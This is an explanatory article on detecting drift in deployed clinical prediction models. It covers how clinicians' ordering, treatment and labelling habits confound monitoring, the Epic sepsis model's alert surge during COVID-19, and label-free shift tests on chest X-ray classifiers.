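# Detecting model drift in deployed clinical AI and separating it from changes in user behaviour

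## How clinical models are monitored, and where clinicians' behaviour enters the data

A clinical AI model makes predictions from patient information such as vital signs, laboratory results or X-rays. It might predict the risk of sepsis in the next few hours, or the probability that an image shows pneumonia. Hospitals use these predictions to raise alerts, decide whom to see first and support diagnosis. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices had 1,016 entries in March 2025.

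Developers fit a model to data from past patients. After deployment, the patients, diseases, equipment and staff habits keep changing, and the model's predictions may become less accurate. Model drift is a change over time in how well a deployed model's outputs match what they should predict. These changes can cause drift even in a locked model, which is one whose parameters stay fixed after deployment.

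Monitoring means checking for drift while the model is in use, and few developers appear to plan for it. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Even with a plan, monitoring is difficult because nearly all the data depend on the behaviour of the clinicians whom the model advises. They order the tests, record the findings, accept or reject the outputs and treat the patients, and how they do these things also changes.

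### One prediction, from record to label

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical warning system for acute hypotension, a sudden fall in blood pressure. The model forecasts mean arterial pressure from the patient's baseline blood pressure and heart rate, and alerts the clinician if it predicts a value below 65 mmHg within the next 15 minutes. The clinician may override the alert by not following it, or may give fluids or a drug that raises blood pressure. The patient's blood pressure 15 minutes later is recorded, and a rule labels the reading as an episode or no episode. Whoever monitors the model then pairs the stored forecast with the stored label.

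The label for hypotension is available within minutes, but the label for 30-day survival takes a month, and a team that waits for it will learn of a fault long after it began. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier proxy, such as how well a 30-day survival model predicts survival at five days.

Teams can also monitor quantities that don't require labels. Guan and colleagues formalise both approaches. With labels, the team computes a performance measure *m* on recent patients and raises an alarm when *m*(recent) < *m*(validation) − δ, where δ is the largest drop it will tolerate. Without labels, the team computes a distance between the inputs (or the model's outputs) from a reference period and those from a recent period, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold.

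Either statistic can be plotted over time on a control chart, which has limits that mark the expected range. One common type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations, so a lasting shift eventually crosses the limit even if no single day looks unusual. When Feng and colleagues simulated the hypotension model and introduced a shift at the 30th patient, the alarm came at the 35th.

### The performance measures on 1,000 patients

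Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients and alerts on the 100 with the highest predicted risk. Suppose also that nobody acts on the alerts, so they don't change any patient's outcome.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not alerted | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerted patients who have, or would have had, the predicted condition. Here it is 50 out of 100, or 50%. PPV matters to a nurse deciding whether an alert is worth responding to. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model alerted on, which here is 50 out of 70, or 71%. A safety committee counting missed cases cares about this measure.

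Both depend on the hospital's alert threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or c-statistic) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calculating it exactly requires every patient's score, but the table allows a rough estimate. Pairing each of the 70 patients who had the event with each of the 930 who did not gives 65,100 pairs. The model alerted only on the patient with the event in 44,000 pairs, only on the other patient in 1,000, and on both or neither in 20,100. Counting each of these 20,100 ties as half a correct ranking gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

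Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. In the table, calibrated risks would average 50% among the alerted patients and 2.2% among the rest. If the model's risks instead averaged 75% and 3.3%, with the patients in the same order and the same 100 alerts, it would predict 105 events where 70 occurred, but PPV, sensitivity and AUROC would not change.

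Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tracked their performance over the next nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they came to overpredict risk. The overprediction grew in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked it strongly to changes in the incidence of kidney injury. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that incidence fell from 7.7% to 6.2% while the c-statistic stayed near 0.75.

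A wider gap between predicted and actual mortality developed in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Again, the c-statistic showed no systematic decline. The original investigators thought surgeons may have become more willing to operate as anaesthetic and postoperative care improved, in which case part of the drift came from a change in clinicians' behaviour.

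PPV can also fall while AUROC stays stable. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, a single-hospital study of deaths after surgery, one family of models had almost the same AUROC during the first wave, but the trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity) became drastically worse. The hospital had relatively few patients in that wave, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But patients died after only about 1% of operations, and when an outcome is that rare, a model can rank patients well and still raise mostly false alarms.

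### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a change in the data a model receives. Guan and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what changes and what stays the same, using *X* for the inputs and *Y* for the outcome.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the risk for a patient with given inputs, *P*(*Y*|*X*), does not. Feng and colleagues describe how COVID-19 shifted the inputs to a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission. The model relied on respiratory rate and on how patients arrived, the pandemic altered both, and performance dropped. The drop alone does not show whether *P*(*Y*|*X*) also changed.

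In a shift of outcome frequency (label shift), *P*(*Y*) changes but patients with the condition look the same as before, so *P*(*X*|*Y*) does not change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) gives the pandemic's effect on pneumonia rates as an example. The table shows what happens when the event becomes half as common, at 35 cases per 1,000 patients. The model still catches 71% of the cases, which is 25, and still alerts wrongly on about 5% of the other patients, which is 52. PPV therefore falls from 50% to about 32%. Sensitivity and AUROC are unchanged because the model still distinguishes patients with the condition from those without it as well as before.

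In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome, *P*(*Y*|*X*), changes, so the same findings carry a different risk. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a widely used sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alarms. COVID-19 had altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The paper also mentions changes in patients' demographics, so even this standard example seems to mix two kinds of shift.

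The kinds of drift also overlap in theory. Halving the event rate in the table lowered an alerted patient's risk from 50% to 32%, which is a change in *P*(*Y*|*X*) even though the disease looks exactly as it did. Authors also disagree on terminology. Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for an expert group at the UK medicines regulator, use "model drift" for a changed input-outcome relation, whereas Guan and colleagues use it for any loss of effectiveness.

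A shift does not always harm performance. The model may give little weight to the input that changed, or it may have learned the relation correctly over the whole range. For example, if a hospital starts to admit younger patients and the model already gives them suitably lower risks, it stays well calibrated. Some shifts even make a model look better, because PPV rises when the outcome becomes more common.

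Harm can also come from a change that nobody would think to report. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI whose recall rate, the share of women called back for further tests, tripled after a software update to the mammography machine, even though the AI model had not changed. An alarm on the inputs is therefore a reason to check performance, and Dolin and colleagues propose testing for changes in inputs and changes in performance as separate statistical hypotheses.

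### Four places where user behaviour enters

Clinicians' behaviour first enters the data through the model's inputs. A laboratory value is in the record because somebody ordered the test, and clinicians test sick patients more. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that, in a sample of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia, the severely ill (class 4 on the standard anaesthetic scale) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy (class 1). Hospitals collect most routine samples in the early morning, so a test ordered at another hour often means that someone was worried. According to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour of the order predicts mortality, in some cases better than the result does.

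A model trained on such records learns partly from ordering habits. If the hospital then adopts a new order set (a ready-made bundle of tests), those habits change suddenly while the patients stay the same, and Finlayson and colleagues warn that this can heavily affect the model's output. Such changes may matter more than changes in the patients. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several deployed systems, found that missing inputs and late data were more closely associated with loss of calibration than demographics or outcome frequency were, though this doesn't establish what caused the loss.

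The next signal is the clinician's response to the output. The override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians override, is attractive because it is available before the patient's outcome is known. Some hospitals record clinicians' responses in more detail. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) covers six hospitals and recommends a feedback loop that captures clinicians' agreement, their corrections and patients' outcomes. The loop would follow a period in silent mode, during which the software logs outputs without showing them to clinicians.

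But agreement depends on the clinician as much as on the model. Staff who are tired of pop-ups override good alerts along with bad ones, and staff who trust a system too much accept its mistakes. Finlayson and colleagues cite mammography, where overreliance on computer-aided diagnosis made radiologists worse at finding disease. Their agreement with the software could have been high even as their detection got worse.

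A treatment prompted by the model can change the outcome the model is later judged against. This is usually called a confounding medical intervention. Suppose the hypotension alert fires, the nurse gives fluids and the pressure holds. Either the alert was wrong or the treatment worked, and the record looks the same in both cases. Feng and colleagues observe that, as a result, the more effective an AI system is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

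Finally, clinicians' behaviour affects the label, because a condition gets into the record only if someone looks for it. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of 27 studies of delirium, an acute state of confusion. Staff assessed patients by methods ranging from a structured interview to a later reading of the chart, some once a day and some more often, and the incidence of delirium varied widely as a result.

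A model's alerts can influence which patients get tested. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for alerted patients, they will find cases among them and miss cases among the rest, so the model will seem more sensitive than it is. Statisticians have studied this verification bias in diagnostic tests since the 1980s. Treatment pushes the figures in the opposite direction because it makes alerts look false. Both effects can occur on the same ward, and in an unlucky case they could cancel out, leaving measured performance steady.

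### The identification problem

Suppose a model's positive predictive value (PPV) falls from 50% to 40% over a year. The condition may have become rarer, or it may now present differently, so that the patterns the model learned no longer fit. A new order set may have changed the inputs. Nurses may have begun to treat alerted patients sooner, or doctors may be testing them less thoroughly. Any of these changes could produce the same drop, and collecting more PPV data would only measure it more precisely. This is an identification problem, and to separate the explanations a team needs a second measurement, an assumption or a comparison group.

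A second measurement can be as simple as a chart of how often alerted patients receive treatment. It can also be adjudication, in which independent experts review a sample of cases and decide whether the model's output was right. For the purely statistical part, Feng and colleagues recommend methods that refit the model to recent data and compare it with the original. These methods detect changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, but not changes in the mix of patients. They narrow the possible causes but can't identify which one is responsible, because new treatment of alerted patients alters that relation just as a new disease would.

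In a later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) study a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, where clinicians may book a follow-up visit for patients at high risk. If the visits prevent readmissions, the observed PPV is too low. Giving extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their risk can correct this, but the method relies on two assumptions in place of data that nobody has. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment, and the recorded variables must capture every factor that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome.

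Neither condition can be fully confirmed from the data. The first is more likely to fail when the model is more accurate, because clinicians who rely on a good model will treat nearly all the high-risk patients and hardly any of the others. Skipping the correction is also risky. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the uncorrected chart detected a shift fastest when the whole population had changed, but it was among the slowest in other settings.

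Using a comparison group requires fewer assumptions, and the easiest one to obtain is an earlier period. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk algorithm used across the US Veterans Health Administration, comparing drift before the pandemic with drift from 2019 to 2020 to separate slow changes in practice from the sudden shock. However, this comparison cannot distinguish the pandemic's effects from those of anything else that changed in 2020.

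Patients treated at the same time without the model's output make a better comparison. Feng and colleagues consider it statistically best to choose some patients at random and withhold the predictions from their clinicians. They add that the ethics of doing this need examination, and that hospital quality improvement is usually limited to minor variations on standard care.

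## Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals as COVID-19 arrived

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose electronic record software many US hospitals use, released a model to warn staff before sepsis sets in. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression, which multiplies items from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) that the model produces a new score every 20 minutes and that Epic suggests an alert threshold between 5 and 8. The University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

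This model is locked, meaning its weights are fixed, so the increase in its alerts in the spring of 2020 had to come from changes in the patients or in what staff recorded about them.

### Fewer patients, more alerts

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores from four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals' timelines by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They applied an alert threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day, so that different local settings and repeated alerts on one patient could not distort the totals.

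| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28 days after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

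Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients with an alert more than doubled.

Part of that doubling could have happened without any extra alerts. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the patients who stayed away were probably healthier than those who remained. In the extreme case, if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would give a share of 14.4%. The drop in patient numbers alone cannot raise the share above that, so the observed 20.5% also required 410 additional alerts a day. Either the new patients scored higher than the ones they replaced, or staff were recording more of the things that raise a score.

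A monitoring team would have detected the change two weeks earlier by plotting the share of patients alerted than by plotting the number of alerts. This assumes a control chart with its upper limit three standard deviations above the average for the eight weeks before the first case. The share would have passed its limit of 10.3% in the week beginning on day 7, when staff were receiving no more alerts than usual. The number of alerts would have been just under its limit of about 1,047 a day in the week beginning on day 14, at 1,042 a day, and passed it a week later. A single hospital's chart would be noisier than these pooled figures. Wong and colleagues found that the share rose at most of the larger hospitals but varied more among the smaller ones.

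Neither chart measures whether the alerts were correct. Suppose 12% of alerts were correct before the pandemic, or about 114 of the 953. With the same later total of 1,363 alerts, PPV would have risen to 38% if all 410 additional alerts went to patients with sepsis, and fallen to 8% if none did. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy, and they list this as a limitation.

The 12% is close to what the model had achieved at Michigan. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations there, of which 7% involved sepsis. The data came from ten months in 2018 and 2019, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The model alerted on 18% of hospitalised patients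 and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. Its AUROC was about 0.63, whereas figures from its developer, Epic, reached 0.83. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who worked on the study, attributed the gap to how sepsis was defined. He said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

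A steady level of alerts is therefore no evidence that a model works well. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients alerted stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. A team watching only that figure would have seen nothing wrong, even though the model had recently missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at one of the participating health systems.

### The pause at the University of Michigan

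Nurses at the University of Michigan raised the problem. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh as saying that they reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The pause in April 2020 came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Daily alerts across the 24 hospitals were then 43% to 55% above their earlier level, consistent with the nurses' reports.

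Two papers explain the rise differently. In July 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* called the alerts spurious and blamed dataset shift. One of its authors chaired the committee that switched the model off. Four months later, Wong and colleagues wrote only that dataset shift could have been responsible, and noted that cancelled operations and sicker patients could also explain the higher share. Singh is an author of both papers. Wong and colleagues' more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because neither paper reports how many of the alerted patients had sepsis.

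The case for model drift starts with the changed link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds some indirect support from a later comparison of nine hospitals. Across more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to mid-2022, the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. If the same pattern holds within one hospital over time, losing the elective patients would have hurt performance.

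But according to Kamran and colleagues, the same research found that the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite a large difference in alerts. This is evidence against a collapse in AUROC. PPV may still have fallen, because it can fall while AUROC stays stable.

The alerts may also have been correct. Wong and colleagues cite evidence that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Some of these patients would have met a definition of sepsis based on organ failure. The choice of definition can greatly change the number of cases, even in ordinary times. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,832 cases among 198,494 hospital encounters under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. Even a correct alert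 on a COVID-19 patient could be of little use, because hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis.

The third possibility is that staff had too little time to respond, whatever the quality of the alerts. A nurse who handled every alert for five patients would have received about one every other day before the pandemic and one every day by the third week after the first case. Any staff shortage would have increased that load. Singh pointed out that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number of alerts, but the study did not measure staffing or alert fatigue.

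All three explanations could be true at once. Pausing the alerts was defensible under any of them, because alerts don't help patients if staff have no time to act on them. Deciding how to bring the alerts back is harder, because each explanation calls for a different remedy. A drifting model needs refitting, correct alerts on COVID-19 patients need a different clinical response, and overstretched staff need a higher threshold or someone else to screen the alerts. To help choose between these, experts could have adjudicated, say, 100 alerted patients from February and 100 from April, and compared how many in each group had sepsis.

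The letter on dataset shift gives clinicians a formal role in this kind of detection. They should notice when a model's predictions disagree with their own judgement, and consider whether their own practice has recently changed. The letter also recommends that hospital committees make concerns easy to report and tell the person who raised one what happened next. At Michigan, complaints led to a decision within weeks, with no need to wait for outcome data. However, complaints are a one-sided signal, because nurses notice when there are too many alerts but have no similar prompt to report a patient on whom the model failed to alert.

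### Clinicians' suspicion as an input

The letter also lists changes in clinicians' behaviour among the causes of dataset shift. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give an example in the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*. When the US Medicare and Medicaid agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among these patients fell. Patients cannot have changed that quickly, so most of the rise must have come from changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses.

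Clinicians can affect the Epic model more directly, through its inputs. Kamran and colleagues examined whether the model identified patients with sepsis before clinicians did, using 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Since nobody records when a doctor first suspects sepsis, they used orders for blood cultures, lactate tests (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen), antibiotics and intravenous fluids as a stand-in. They calculated the AUROC from each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-offs.

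| Scores counted until | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.87 |
| Patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| First order for fluids | 0.61 |
| First order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 |
| First order for a blood culture | 0.53 |
| First order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 |
| First order of any of the four kinds | 0.47 |

The figure of 0.87 includes scores from after patients had already developed sepsis, so it is a poor measure of early warning. The AUROC was 0.62 when only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria were counted, but in 84.8% of sepsis cases clinicians had already placed at least one of the four kinds of order by then. Before any such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance. At Michigan's threshold, it flagged 20% of sepsis cases in that period, compared with 38% up to the time patients met the criteria, and its PPV was 5%.

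An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information, which could by itself lower the AUROC. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. When they moved the cut-off from meeting the criteria to the first sign of treatment, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. As a rough estimate, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have occurred even if it had not used orders, and the remaining 0.06 reflects its greater dependence on what clinicians had ordered.

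Kamran and colleagues suspect that one cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suggested in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data encoded, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The study covers one medical centre, and experts still disagree on how to define sepsis.

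If orders raise a patient's score, a change in ordering can produce alerts without any change in the patients. Epic's weights are proprietary, so this example uses a simplified model in which ordering a lactate test doubles the predicted odds of sepsis. A patient's predicted risk rises from 4% to 7.7% as soon as a doctor orders the test, which crosses a threshold of 6. If a hospital adds lactate to a standard bundle for every patient with a fever, many patients will cross the threshold on the same day. Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine order sets may inflate risk scores this way.

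The new bundle would also make a lactate order less informative. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order lactate for the 100 who worry them most, 30 of whom have it. A patient with an order then has a 30% chance of sepsis. After the bundle arrives, 500 patients get the test, including 40 with sepsis, so the chance falls to 8%. The locked model still doubles a patient's odds of sepsis whenever lactate is ordered. Its alerts increase and its PPV falls, so it has drifted even though only the doctors' ordering changed.

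Some of the 410 additional alerts in spring 2020 could have arisen this way, for example if doctors gave antibiotics to COVID-19 patients as a precaution. Wong and colleagues did not count orders, so the size of the effect is unknown. Charting lactate tests, blood cultures and antibiotic orders per patient alongside the alert count would have helped to show it, particularly for patients without COVID-19.

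Changes in ordering habits can also make the model look better. If doctors started to order blood cultures two hours sooner, more of the scores calculated before patients met the sepsis criteria would reflect the doctors' suspicion, and the AUROC for those scores would probably rise. The hospital might then mistake the effect of earlier ordering for an improvement in the model.

### The revised model

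Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many small decision trees combined instead of the original's regression, and hospitals can train it on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic figures showing that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version for live alerts in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's models generally performed worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in the company's own figures. The trade outlet TechTarget reports that the review's pooled AUROC for the sepsis model was 0.65.

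Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, so the new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicion. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, PPV was between 13% and 26%, which means most alerts were still false. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another.

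Staff behaviour also affects which patients the new model can score reliably. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a complete blood count is available, and hospitals differ in how quickly they draw blood and run the test. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for this reason, compared with 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model in silent mode from March to August 2024 at Mass General Brigham, one of the four health systems in the 2020 count. They measured performance weekly and detected no drift, but five and a half months without an upheaval like COVID-19 is a mild test. The AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75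 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. The lactate restriction also raised a summary of PPV across all thresholds from 0.24 to 0.38. It probably changed the mix of patients too, so the drop in AUROC may overstate how much the model relies on lactate orders.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine near Boston. The model also ran silently there, without local training. Its AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers used each patient's highest score, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses receive alerts one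 at a time, so the second analysis is closer to their experience. Dutta and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.84 over the same eight-hour horizon, and local training may explain part of the difference.

Faster patient turnover can also raise alert counts. In the Tufts data, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours of a stay crossed the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A hospital that admits more patients and discharges them sooner will therefore get more alerts per occupied bed, even if its patients are no sicker.

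Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because their hospitals depended on the alerts for care. They acknowledge that the new alerts may have led clinicians to order more cultures and antibiotics. Their definition of sepsis requires both, so extra orders could have created extra cases among alerted patients and made the model look more accurate. To check, they compared the rate of sepsis with earlier years and found no significant difference at any site. This is reassuring about large changes, but the overall rate could have stayed level if clinicians tested alerted patients more and other patients less. The earlier rates also come from years when the original model was already sending alerts at all four sites.

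## Chest X-ray classifiers when COVID-19 appeared in the images

The Epic sepsis model uses clinicians' orders as inputs, so a change in ordering can set off its alerts. A chest X-ray classifier receives only the image and outputs a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. In early 2020, the images changed because COVID-19 produces hazy patches in both lungs. This pattern had been uncommon, so the older X-rays used to train classifiers included few examples of it.

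Measuring a classifier's accuracy on such images requires a correct label for each one, and expert labels are slow and expensive to obtain. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested methods that work without these labels. The methods compare recent X-rays with earlier ones and raise an alarm if the two sets differ more than chance would explain.

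### How a label-free test works

The procedure follows one that Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tested in *Failing Loudly* (2018) on standard datasets of small images, such as handwritten digits. The first step is to choose a reference period. Comparing new images with a fixed reference, such as the images used to validate the model, shows how much today's patients differ from those on whom the hospital approved the model. A reference that moves forward with time shows only recent change, so the alarm stops once the reference includes the new kind of patient.

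Next, the team reduces each image to a short list of numbers, because two-sample tests work poorly on raw images. The X-rays in Kore and colleagues' study had 224 × 224 pixels, or about 50,000 values each. The researchers shortened them in three ways. The first used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images by trying to rebuild the originals from the compressed versions, to produce 512 numbers per image. The second kept only the classifier's own outputs, a probability for each of 14 findings. The third joined the two lists.

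A two-sample test then compares the recent numbers with the reference numbers. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one measure at a time, such as the pneumonia probability. For each possible value, it calculates the share of images that score below that value in each period, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. If 80% of reference images score below 0.3 but only 65% of recent images do, the largest gap is at least 15 percentage points.

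Kore and colleagues used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole lists at once. It starts from a similarity score for any two images, close to 1 if their lists nearly match and close to 0 if they are far apart. The squared distance between the two periods is then:

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the recent window) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

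If both sets come from the same kind of patients, the three averages nearly cancel. To find out how large a distance chance alone could produce, the team shuffles the images between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the one between the original sets.

Fourteen independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm 51% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 500 images in each period, a single Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 8.6 percentage points to detect a shift, and the correction for 14 tests raises this to about 11.3. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that the correction is too strict when the tests are correlated, as they would be for pneumonia and lung opacity,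 so the team would miss some real shifts.

MMD avoids this problem by making one comparison per window, but a team that runs it weekly at the 5% level should still expect two or three false alarms a year. Kore and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, so a single p-value just below 0.05 in their results is weak evidence of a shift.

### The first wave in Mississauga

The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The researchers adjusted a classifier that others had trained on a public dataset, using 10,000 local X-rays from early 2016, and then left it unchanged. They labelled the X-rays with software that extracted which of the 14 findings each radiologist's report mentioned.

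To follow the pandemic, the researchers compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from another that began 30 days after the first ended, then moved both periods forward. When too few patients came for X-rays at the start of the pandemic, they lengthened the period until they had 500. The combined test, which used the autoencoder's numbers and the classifier's outputs, detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The second alarm makes sense with a moving reference, because by then the reference set contained the pandemic's patients.

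The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed, but a large drop in one finding can have little effect on that average. If the AUROC for one finding fell by 0.14 and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.01. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive but also very noisy.

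The classifier may also have kept ranking images well because the pandemic did not make its task much harder. It looked for findings chosen before COVID-19, and a hazy patch caused by the new virus is still an opacity. A classifier that marks it as one will match the report but give little help to a doctor who needs to tell COVID-19 from bacterial pneumonia. Kore and colleagues also warn that software trained to label images from older reports may make different mistakes on new ones, which could hide a change in the classifier's performance.

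The alarm doesn't show what changed in the images. COVID-19 brought a new pattern, and public health rules kept many patients with other diseases away. Either could have triggered the alarm, just as either could have raised the share of patients with sepsis alerts.

### How large a shift the test can detect

The researchers also created shifts of known size. They drew a reference set of 4,000 X-rays that represented the hospital's patients, and a second set of 4,000 in which they replaced between 5% and 50% of the images with X-rays from one group. The combined test detected the change when they replaced 5% of the images with X-rays of patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% before it detected a shift toward patients over 65 or toward inpatients.

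These percentages exaggerate the difference. Young adults made up 6% of patients, so the 5% replacement raised their share to 10.7%. Patients over 65 already made up 62%, and the 30% replacement raised their share to 73.4%. The test therefore needed a rise of about 5 percentage points for young adults and 11 for patients over 65. MMD grows with the rise in a group's share multiplied by how much its images differ from other patients' images, so a smaller rise may have been enough for young adults because their X-rays are more distinctive. Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, but they regard it as a possible source of inequity because the same monitoring would protect some groups better than others.

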